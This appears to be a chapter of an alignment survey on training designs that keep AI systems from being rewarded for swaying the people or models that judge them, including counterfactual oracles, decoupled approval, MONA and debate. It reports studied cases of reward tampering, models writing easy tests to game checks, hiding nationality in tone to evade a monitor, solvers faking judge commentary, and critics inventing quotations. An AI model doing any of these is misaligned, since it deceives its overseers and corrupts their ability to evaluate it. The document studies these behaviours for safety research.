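An exaggerated abstract can win readers for a manuscript, but it affects training only if some score depends on those readers. Several designs therefore let people read and use a system's output but arrange the scoring so that the system gains nothing from what readers then believe or do. Their inventors mostly had in mind far more capable systems and worse kinds of influence than a missing sentence. Even so, a useful test of each design is whether the smooth bridge report would still score higher than the careful one.

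### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward if it escapes its operators' control, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it. If the operators read each answer and then reward it, the oracle will choose an answer that frees it.

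One of their two designs, the *counterfactual oracle*, never earns anything from an answer that a person has read. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer, which happens only rarely. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits until the truth is known, compares it with the answer and pays a reward for accuracy. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote. Let $E$ be the event that the answer stays hidden, $R$ the reward for accuracy, and $I_E$ a number that is 1 if $E$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's reward is then

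$$R' = I_E \cdot R$$

Suppose the question is about a number $F$, such as a company's profit next year, and the accuracy reward for the answer $o$ is $-(F-o)^2$. Over the hidden answers, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[-(F-o)^2 \mid E] = -\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) - o\big)^2$$

Nobody reads $o$ in these cases, so $o$ can't change the variance or the average of $F$. The best answer is therefore $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the average value $F$ would have if nobody read the answer. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer.

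Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number $i$ made a profit of $26 - i$. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would make 6 on its own, a public forecast of 6 leads to a profit of $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts didn't, because people's reactions to them changed the profits.

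An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would instead announce 10.5 for the same company, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, but announcing it would also raise the profit by 4.5. So the counterfactual oracle is less accurate about the world in which people read its answers, because it isn't rewarded for changing that world.

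The design requires many more questions than scores. If it hides 1% of the answers, a developer who needs 1,000 scores has to ask roughly 100,000 questions and never gets to read the 1,000 answers that are scored. Somebody also has to find out the truth in those hidden cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people actually test the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

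People may also unintentionally undo the hiding. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect that operators who lose an answer they wanted will rephrase the question and ask again. The oracle's first answer is then scored after people have read its second. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against putting the same question to another oracle.

The problem can arise even if everybody follows the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own forecast but people saw the other oracle's. With the profits from the experiment, if one oracle's public forecast is 6, the other should predict 7.8. The best reply to 7.8 is $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 7.8 = 8.88$, and further replies approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that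 each oracle was designed to avoid.

For bridge reports, the automatic scorer is the harder part of the design. A program can check a forecast of next year's repair bill against the actual bill, but it can't check whether a two-page report is true. If the developer asks a reviewer to score the hidden reports instead, the design still removes any reward for influencing the roads department, because the department never sees the scored reports. But the reviewer does read them, and she gives the smooth one an 8, so the design still rewards influencing her.

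The developer could instead ask an engineer to write her own report on the same bridge and have a program measure how similar the two reports are. The system can't sway an engineer who never reads its work, but the program can misjudge similarity. If it counts shared words, it may reward a report that sounds like the engineer's but recommends the wrong repair. A language model could compare the meanings, but tone and formatting can sway its judgment. With either method, a report that improved on the engineer's would lose points for differing from it.

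### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of allowed answers. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. The operators make sure that nothing on the list could lead to the oracle's release, for instance by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

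Because people see the answers, they can act on them before the oracle gets its reward. If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, and the chosen company comes in at rank $r(o)$, the reward could be

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

which is 1 for the best company on the list and 0 for the worst. This works badly if naming a company makes investors buy its shares, since the oracle then gains by choosing the company it can push up furthest. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions to which the best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

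The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its next answer. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, so the oracle has 32 possible answers. Two answers together make one of 1,024 messages, and nobody has checked that all of those are safe. An oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions could send a dangerous message in harmless pieces. Two separate oracles could do the same if the operators can't check and reward the first half of an answer before asking for the second.

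For the bridge, the list might be "replace the bearing", "inspect again in six months", "close the bridge" and "do nothing". The system picks an option instead of writing a report, so it can't sway the engineer through what it leaves out or the tone it adopts, but the engineer also gets no explanation. A list of full reports would be too long for anyone to check for misleading ones. Even with only two choices for each of 1,000 words, there would be $2^{1000}$ possible reports.

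A choice from a short list can still sway a judge. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using the design to choose research projects. A funder would support the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They say the funder's assessment could be entirely subjective. But an oracle that understood the funder would choose the project most likely to impress her by the time she compares the two. That could be one with striking early results that don't hold up, which would mislead her even though the list prevents the oracle from praising the project.

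### Scoring one action and carrying out another

Both oracle designs restrict which questions people can ask or which answers they can get. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, keep ordinary training but break the link between what a system does and what it gets scores for. In their setting, a supervisor gives each action a score for its overall desirability, including its long-term consequences, and the system tries to get the highest score for its next action. The system can also interfere with the device that delivers the scores. Each round of training has four steps:

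1. The system's current policy draws two actions independently: an action $a$ to carry out and a query $k$ to ask about.
2. The system carries out $a$, which may disturb the device.
3. The supervisor scores $k$, and the score reaches the system through the device.
4. Training uses this score to adjust the probability of $k$.

Let $\delta(k)$ be the supervisor's true score, and suppose that tampering adds an amount $c$ to whatever score is passing through the device. Uesato and colleagues call this an additive, query-independent corruption. If $\pi(k)$ is the probability of $k$ under the policy, the average update is, apart from the step size,

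$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k)]$$

The term with $c$ splits into a product of two averages because $c$ depends only on $a$, which the policy drew independently of $k$. The last average equals $\sum_k \pi(k) \nabla \log \pi(k) = \sum_k \nabla \pi(k)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. So on average, training proceeds as if nobody could tamper with the device.

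Suppose the system can either work, which deserves a score of 6, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any score passing through the device. If training scored the action the system carried out, tampering would get 10 and work would get 6. If the action in the query is instead drawn separately from the action carried out, tampering adds the same 10 whichever action the query is about. A system that starts out equally likely to do either tampers half the time, which adds 5 to the average score of both queries. Queries about work then average 11 and queries about tampering average 5, so work still scores 6 points higher.

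The proof depends on $c$ being the same for every query. When the query is a text and the supervisor has to read it, part of the corruption comes from the text. In the notation used earlier for the reviewer, a report $y$ gets the score it deserves, $J_K(y)$, plus its swaying figure $s(y)$. If a delivered report has also put her in a good mood and added $c$ to every mark, the average update becomes

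$$\mathbb{E}[J_K(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

The mood term cancels, but the swaying figure $s(y)$ doesn't, because it depends on the same report as $\nabla \log \pi(y)$. The remaining term equals $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)]$, the direction in which the average amount of swaying rises fastest. Training therefore rewards each point of swaying as much as each point of quality.

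If the system is equally likely to write each of the three bridge reports, the gap between a report's score and the average has one part from quality and one from swaying:

| Report | From quality | From swaying | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | +2.7 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Smooth | +0.7 | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Soothing | −3.3 | +2.0 | −1.3 |

Decoupling leaves the totals the same as under ordinary training, because the reviewer can't score a report without reading it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the general problem of what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. They suspect that decoupling may still work if such actions are rare enough. They may be rare for an agent that only sometimes encounters a scoring device, but almost any report affects its reader's opinion of it.

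Decoupling, where the system delivers one report and is scored on a different one that nobody uses, helps with influence that carries over from one report to another. Training doesn't reinforce a compliment in the delivered report, even if it leaves the reviewer generous all afternoon. It also doesn't reinforce the delivered report for making her more tolerant of missing readings. But while she stays tolerant, scored reports that omit readings will get higher scores, so decoupling doesn't completely remove this kind of influence.

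Uesato and colleagues tested their method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor represents each score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. After standard training, the agent tampered with its scores in 78% of episodes. An agent trained on the supervisor's approval without decoupling did so in 18%, and the decoupled version in 6%. An agent whose rewards didn't depend on the blocks also disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent's remaining tampering was probably accidental.

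Most of the fall in tampering came before decoupling, from making the agent consider only its next approval. Such an agent has no reason to look for the blocks, though without decoupling it still threw them when it came across them. The researchers also tried using a detector to penalise tampering, but that agent tampered in 84% of episodes, partly because it learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

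These 2020 results come from simple agents, and the approval came from a network trained in a version of the world where tampering was impossible. No person had to read the agents' output, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether an agent would learn to sway its supervisor.

### Holding part of the world still

Decoupled approval is a special case of the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, which ignore gains made through parts of the world that the designer marks as delicate. In the causal diagram, the method cuts every arrow that leads into the delicate part, either from the system's actions or from other things those actions change. The arrows leading out of it stay. The score is then

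$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

which is the total reward if action $a$ has its usual effects on everything else, but the delicate part $\mathbf{Z}$ develops as it would have done after a default action $\bar a$. The policy $\pi$ supplies the later actions. With no route left from the action to $\mathbf{Z}$, the theorem about control incentives guarantees that there is none on $\mathbf{Z}$.

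To calculate this score, the designer needs to know what $\mathbf{Z}$ would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how $\mathbf{Z}$ normally changes, or keeping its starting value. In decoupled approval, the scoring device is the delicate part, and its state comes from the separately drawn action $a$. Experiments alone can't identify most path-specific effects that extend over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

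Treating the reviewer's impression of a report as delicate would, as before, give every report the same score. The designer could instead treat the reviewer's lasting standards as delicate, by training a reward model on the scores she gave in January, before she had read any of the system's reports, and using it unchanged for the rest of the year. By December she may no longer care about missing readings, but no report will have scored higher because it made her more tolerant.

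This prevents one way a report can earn an undeserved score. It also excludes anything sensible she has learned since January and keeps the January errors. She gave the smooth report an 8 then too, so the reward model will probably give high scores to reports like it.

### Looking one step ahead

Some influence on a judge benefits a system only later. For example, a system might begin a long job by shaping the standard people will use to assess its later work. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to remove the reward for this.

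Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward for that action plus all the rewards expected afterwards. MONA counts only the current step $i$:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi} \big( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the current situation, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, but only those whose steps seem useful to the overseer beforehand. The overseer must not base her estimate on what happens after the action.

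In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same scores, and the models tried this strategy under both, but MONA gave the easy tests no credit for the points they brought in the next step.

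Another model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the rewritten versions didn't mention nationality, but they described applicants of some nationalities more negatively than others, and the model used the tone to decide. Under MONA, changing an applicant's nationality barely changed the decisions.

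In the bridge example, MONA would help if the system first proposed the reviewer's checklist and then wrote the report. Easy marks on the report wouldn't reward the system for leaving missing readings off the checklist. But a single report has no later rewards to ignore, so MONA is the same as ordinary training, and the smooth report still gets an 8.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has a control incentive on the current situation and its current rewards, including the overseer's approval, but not on later situations or rewards. They note that the system could gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They say MONA can't solve sycophancy when a model flatters a user in a single answer, and they recommend combining it with methods that help people judge single steps.

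Showing raters simulated outcomes, as Liang, Hu and Liu did, may conflict with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back the long-term tricks that MONA removes. In one experiment, they based approval of a rewritten loan application on a second, frozen model's subsequent decision. The model being trained learned to convey the applicant's nationality through tone, and the frozen model used that information. Judging by outcomes can help a judge see through a misleading text, but it also rewards a system for whatever it does to produce those outcomes. The benefit seems more important for a single report on a bridge that the system can't affect, while the risk may be more important for an agent with months of work ahead of it.

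The overseer's foresight also limits what the system can learn. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that the program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players until they saw that it was brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have discouraged it. They don't recommend training today's systems this way, because they think the present risks are too small to justify the loss.

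It is also unclear how well MONA works when a trained model supplies the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied this in a small grid world from the original work. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block the camera that watches the hole and then score twice. In the original work's published data, the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA, it never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath used a learned approval model instead of an exact one, the agent in the best run still never cheated, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

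This doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with around a million in the original work, and they may have rarely cheated because they hadn't learned to do much of anything.

### Training that ignores consequences

Researchers at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, want to exclude consequences from training altogether. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which an *estimator* gives the probability that a statement is true, and a *generator* suggests hypotheses, explanations and arguments for the estimator to assess.

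The estimator's training should have a property they call *consequence invariance*. Predictions have effects, and different utility functions would rank those effects differently. Training is consequence-invariant if the finished estimator, and each update along the way, would be the same under any of these functions. Training on the bridge reviewer's marks fails this test because her mark is an effect of the report, and the updates would be different if she valued different things. Training that compares a probability with a fact already on record can pass, because the prediction can't change the record.

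It is harder to stop the score from rewarding influence when people act on the forecast. In the example with 26 companies, an estimator that learned from public forecasts would discover that announcing 10.5 makes 10.5 come true. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead have the estimator predict what the profit would be if it announced 0, 6 or 10.5. The right answers are 4.2, 7.8 and 10.5, and none of them depends on which forecast the estimator would prefer to come true. If several forecasts would come true if announced, a fixed rule can choose among them without considering which future is better.

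They admit that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem. In the example, if the company publishes a forecast of 6, people can observe that the profit was 7.8, but not what it would have been after a forecast of 10.5. An estimator could therefore be wrong about unpublished forecasts, and the training data would contain nothing to correct it.

Rubi and Johannes describe a similar goal, a *consequence-blind* oracle that ignores its own effects when it chooses a prediction. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they didn't know how to make it more likely through training. An oracle trained only on past events could learn to ignore its influence or to use it, and either would fit the training data equally well. LawZero's proposal is more specific about what training should leave out, but *The Scientist AI* is a non-technical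 overview of unfinished work and reports no experiments.

The generator is more like the system that writes bridge reports. Fornasiere and colleagues allow it to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally. They compare this with mathematical proof systems, where a reliable verifier can use suggestions from an untrusted prover. The comparison works best when the verifier can check everything that matters. An estimator with no preferences about the world can still make mistakes. If developers train the generator on the estimator's approval, the generator's arguments become judged outputs, and training will favour those the estimator overrates.

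LawZero also plans to rewrite the estimator's training data to record who made each claim, which might reduce such mistakes. The estimator would then treat "the bearing is sound" as a claim made in a report and would have to estimate how likely it is to be true. If it had learned that reports of this kind often fail to mention missing readings, it could lower its confidence in the smooth report. Whether it would do so depends on how much it has learned about the system that wrote the report, and the report itself may contain no clues about that system.

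### Text that nobody scores

Developers can also exclude part of a system's output from scoring. OpenAI says it does this during reinforcement learning for chains of thought, the reasoning its models write before they answer. Training scores only the answer, so the reasoning is rewarded for helping to produce a good answer but not for how it looks to a reader.

Leaving the reasoning unscored is meant to let people learn things from it that a scored text would hide. If a developer penalised suspicious remarks in the chain of thought, the model could avoid the penalty by behaving better or by leaving the remarks out. Farquhar and colleagues make this argument in *MONA* about an imagined agent that earns money by sending malicious software. A scanner might catch the software at first, but training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it.

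Their loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. The monitor penalised rewritten applications that mentioned nationality, and the model conveyed nationality through tone instead. But in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded such mentions, and the model still used tone. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. In that run the pressure to hide something didn't come from the text's score, so a model may still hide things in text that isn't scored.

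Unscored text can also pick up habits from scored text, because the same weights produce both. If training rewards confident answers, the reasoning may come to sound confident too. A developer who discards a model because its reasoning looks bad, and keeps trying until the reasoning looks good, is also selecting models by their reasoning, even if training never scores it.

Suppose the bridge system keeps unscored notes while it works, and they record that two of the eight corrosion readings are missing, which the smooth report leaves out. If the reviewer reads the notes before marking the report, she will mark it down, and training will then favour notes that don't mention the gap. The developer could let her see the notes only after she has given her mark. Training would then not push the system to leave the gap out of its notes, and she could still use them when she decides about the repair,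 but the smooth report would already have received a mark of 8.

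## Designs that help the judge resist influence

The reviewer could resist the smooth report's influence if she learned about the missing readings before she graded it. A developer could arrange this by rewarding another system for pointing out faults, or by giving the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the report's author.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, a zero-sum game in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In the bridge example, one system would argue that the report is complete. The other could reply that readings 3 and 7 are missing and name the page of the inspection file that shows this. The reviewer would only have to check that page, and would then lower the smooth report's mark from 8 to 5. A system that expected such an opponent would do better to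 write the careful report.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a false answer fails if the opponent can raise a single fact that contradicts it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that the necessary conditions will hold. The two systems must have the same abilities and real incentives to oppose each other, and one of them must be truthful. The flaw in a false argument must also be possible to find. A dishonest debater may build an argument whose mistake is very hard to locate, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge must also recognise the flaw when it is shown to her.

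*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports some evidence that models argue better for what they believe. This helps a judge find the truth only if the models' beliefs are true, and the study could not test this because its questions were subjective and had no correct answers.

### Early experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their accuracy improved further when the debaters were made more persuasive. The same year, Kenton and colleagues used tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and judges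 who saw a debate weren't consistently more accurate than judges who answered without help.

Part of debate's advantage may come from a weak comparison, because the single adviser in these experiments often had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges under that arrangement were less accurate with a single adviser than with debate, and many errors with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. If the adviser chose its own answer, the choice would at least give the judge a hint about which answer was right.

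The bridge reviewer is like the judges who couldn't see the story, so the more favourable results apply to her, provided the opponent has the inspection file.

### Newer results with people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers selected the human judges so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

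| Judge | Help | Correct before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Debate | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% → 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% → 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% → 47.5% |

The improvement among people who read a debate was statistically significant, but it is less clear that debate helped more than the single adviser. The percentages correspond to groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference between them afterwards could easily be chance. The debate group also started well below 50%, so guessing again would have raised its score towards 50%. Among the models, the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 after a debate may also be chance, but the drop for Gemma, a small open model, is too large to be chance.

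In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not assign any model an answer to defend. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic then decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher at telling right solutions from wrong ones with the critic than with a single adviser. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

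The critics in those two pairings were no better than their judges at recognising a correct solution. The judges also checked less for themselves. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one, summarising the critic's opinion instead. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of a better critic from that of more capable models in general. In the successful pairings, the critic's first message accounted for all of the benefit, so a developer who wants a single verdict could skip the rebuttals.

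### Training against a critic

A judge that handles ordinary outputs well may still fail once a system trains on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used one Gemini model in two roles, as a solver that wrote solutions and a critic that wrote critiques of them. A weaker, frozen Gemini model read both and judged eight times whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of verdicts that the answer was right, and the critic's was $1 - r$. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure how often the judge was wrong.

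Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to add commentary written as if it came from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained it. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on correct answers.

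The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate. That may matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to sway the judge too. Without a length limit, it won on almost every problem by writing long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Against an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because only attacks earned reward. The researchers think a critic will exploit its judge by default unless developers restrict it.

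### Are two persuaders worse than one?

These critiques suggest an objection to debate. If one persuasive system can mislead the reviewer, adding a second gives her another source of misleading arguments.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rhetoric moves people who judge debates. In the study, 369 people read debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or early information as an anchor. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a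 smaller effect. They also didn't test a single adviser, so the result doesn't show that a debate is worse than one adviser.

The reply is that opponents push in opposite directions. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be how strongly the evidence supports each side, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ how far each side sways the judge. She decides for A if

$$q_A - q_B > s_B - s_A$$

If both sides sway her equally, the right-hand side is zero and the better-supported answer wins. With a single adviser, nothing offsets $s$. But two opposing advisers rarely sway her by exactly the same amount. If each amount varies from case to case with variance $\sigma^2$, and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. That is less than the variance from one adviser only if $\rho$ is above one half. So two advisers whose skill varies independently add more noise than one, even though they cancel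 the steady push towards a single adviser's answer.

The experiments support the reply when one side can point to something the judge can check. In Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks, a critic helped more than a second independent adviser, so the critic's advantage didn't come merely from providing a second opinion. The bridge reviewer gains from an opponent if she can open the inspection file at the page the opponent cites. If she can't, she is left with one claim that the readings are complete and another that two are missing, and she may believe whichever sounds more confident.

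When the verdict is correct, debaters still have some influence on the judge because they can choose which true points to mention and how to frame them, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

### Checking a stronger system

Computer scientists have studied a stricter kind of questioning, the *interactive proof*, for decades. A powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions the prover can't predict.

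Suppose a colour-blind man doubts that two pens are different colours. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to a woman who says she can see the difference. She has to tell him whether he swapped them. If the pens were identical, she could only guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. By repeating the test, he can become almost certain of a difference he can't see, and it doesn't matter how persuasive she is.

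The classical theorems about such proofs require a precise mathematical definition of the task, but many AI tasks contain steps that only a person can judge, such as whether a contract clause is acceptable. The theory treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers but whose inner workings can't be examined, and the main classical results fail when a computation can use such a black box.

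*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses two competing provers to avoid this problem. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is good only if a person would accept every clause. One prover claims that she would. If this is false, the other prover names a clause she would reject, and she reads only that clause. For longer reasoning, one prover writes out the steps and the other can stop it at a wrong step, which the verifier then checks.

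"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the number of human judgments needn't grow with the length of the task. The honest system also needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even if the dishonest system has unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theory of debate, an honest system might have needed an impossibly long search to win. "Doubly efficient" refers to these savings for the verifier, which relies on the human judgments, and for the honest prover. Both systems must be able to predict human judgments accurately and to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time.

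These theorems don't protect the person who reads the disputed clause. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, they define the correct answer as her judgment, so her answer counts as right even if the clause's wording sways her. An earlier version of the debate paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), leaves fallible human judgment as an open problem. The protocol does give the systems less opportunity to sway her, because she judges one small step instead of a long document.

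### One prover instead of two

Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) examine when the verifier can manage without an opposing system, which is not always possible. If one of the 1,000 clauses is bad and nobody points to it, a person who reads 50 clauses at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Other researchers had already proved that no single-prover method works efficiently for every task that consults a black box, because some results depend on every answer the box gives.

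Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the black box's answers are wrong. To get a false result accepted, a prover must then falsify more than that fraction. The chance that $k$ random checks all miss the false answers is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, 90 checks reduce this to about 1%, whether the task involves a thousand judgments or a million.

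The version of their method that requires the least work from the verifier has three steps. First, the prover writes down all the questions and answers and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that it can't change them later. It then proves by a standard method that these answers lead to the claimed result. Finally, the verifier picks random entries, has the prover reveal them, and compares them with real judgments. This version is secure only against provers with realistic limits on their computing power. The other versions for robust tasks are secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work.

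The paper also covers tasks that aren't robust, if the black box is a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the prover's answers come from the wrong polynomial and there are far more than $d$ points to choose from, a check at one random point will almost certainly expose the error, so the verifier needs to consult the black box only once. People can put a database into this form, but there is little reason to think that human judgment has it.

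For human judgment, the important assumption is robustness. Chen and colleagues argue that a result that depends on a few human answers wouldn't mean much anyway, because people make mistakes. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This doesn't work well for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own example, a long legal contract, which they chose because a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose five people judge each of the 1,000 clauses. A prover can still make a bad contract pass as good by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. The verifier would have to check about 1,000 answers to have a roughly even chance of noticing, which is as much work as judging every clause once. The smooth bridge report has the same problem because it misleads through one omission, so an opponent who can point to that omission helps.

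### Judges who can look things up

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave model judges evidence from outside the answers. Before comparing two answers, their system decides which tools would help. It can search the web to check facts and run code to test a program or a calculation. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary model judge.

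Tools helped most with difficult programming problems. Without them, the judges picked the correct program 26 to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The wrong programs came from GPT-4, and the judges were related models that may have favored its style. Tools raised the accuracy of a judge with detailed instructions from 38% to 72%.

On long factual texts, adding tools improved a GPT-4o judge with a short instruction from 63% to 81%. But more detailed instructions alone raised the same model to 78%, and adding tools to those raised it only to 80%. On hard mathematics problems, the judge with detailed instructions beat every version with tools. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The system had chosen the wrong tool in 9 of 30 failures the researchers examined.

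Running a program produces evidence that its author can't change by writing more persuasively. A web search protects the judge less, because the judge still has to interpret the results. Neither would help with the bridge, whose corrosion readings aren't on the web, so the reviewer's judge needs access to the inspection file.

Quotation checks take less work. A program can search the source for the exact words that a system claims to quote. This would have caught the quotations that Kenton's critic invented, but it can't detect a real quotation taken out of context or a relevant passage that nobody quotes.

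A critic can help even outside a debate. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which critiques by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported flaws that weren't there. Extra time helps only if the judge can use it to check something. The students in Wen's experiment spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but still misjudged more of them. With another hour, the bridge reviewer could reread her two pages, but they don't contain the missing readings.

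### Blind comparison, rubrics and fresh judges

Developers can also change the scoring procedure. In a *blind comparison*, the judge doesn't know who wrote which text, so neither reputation nor a label such as "your own selection" can affect her verdict. But she still sees the tone, length and formatting. And when Kenton and colleagues had their judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster.

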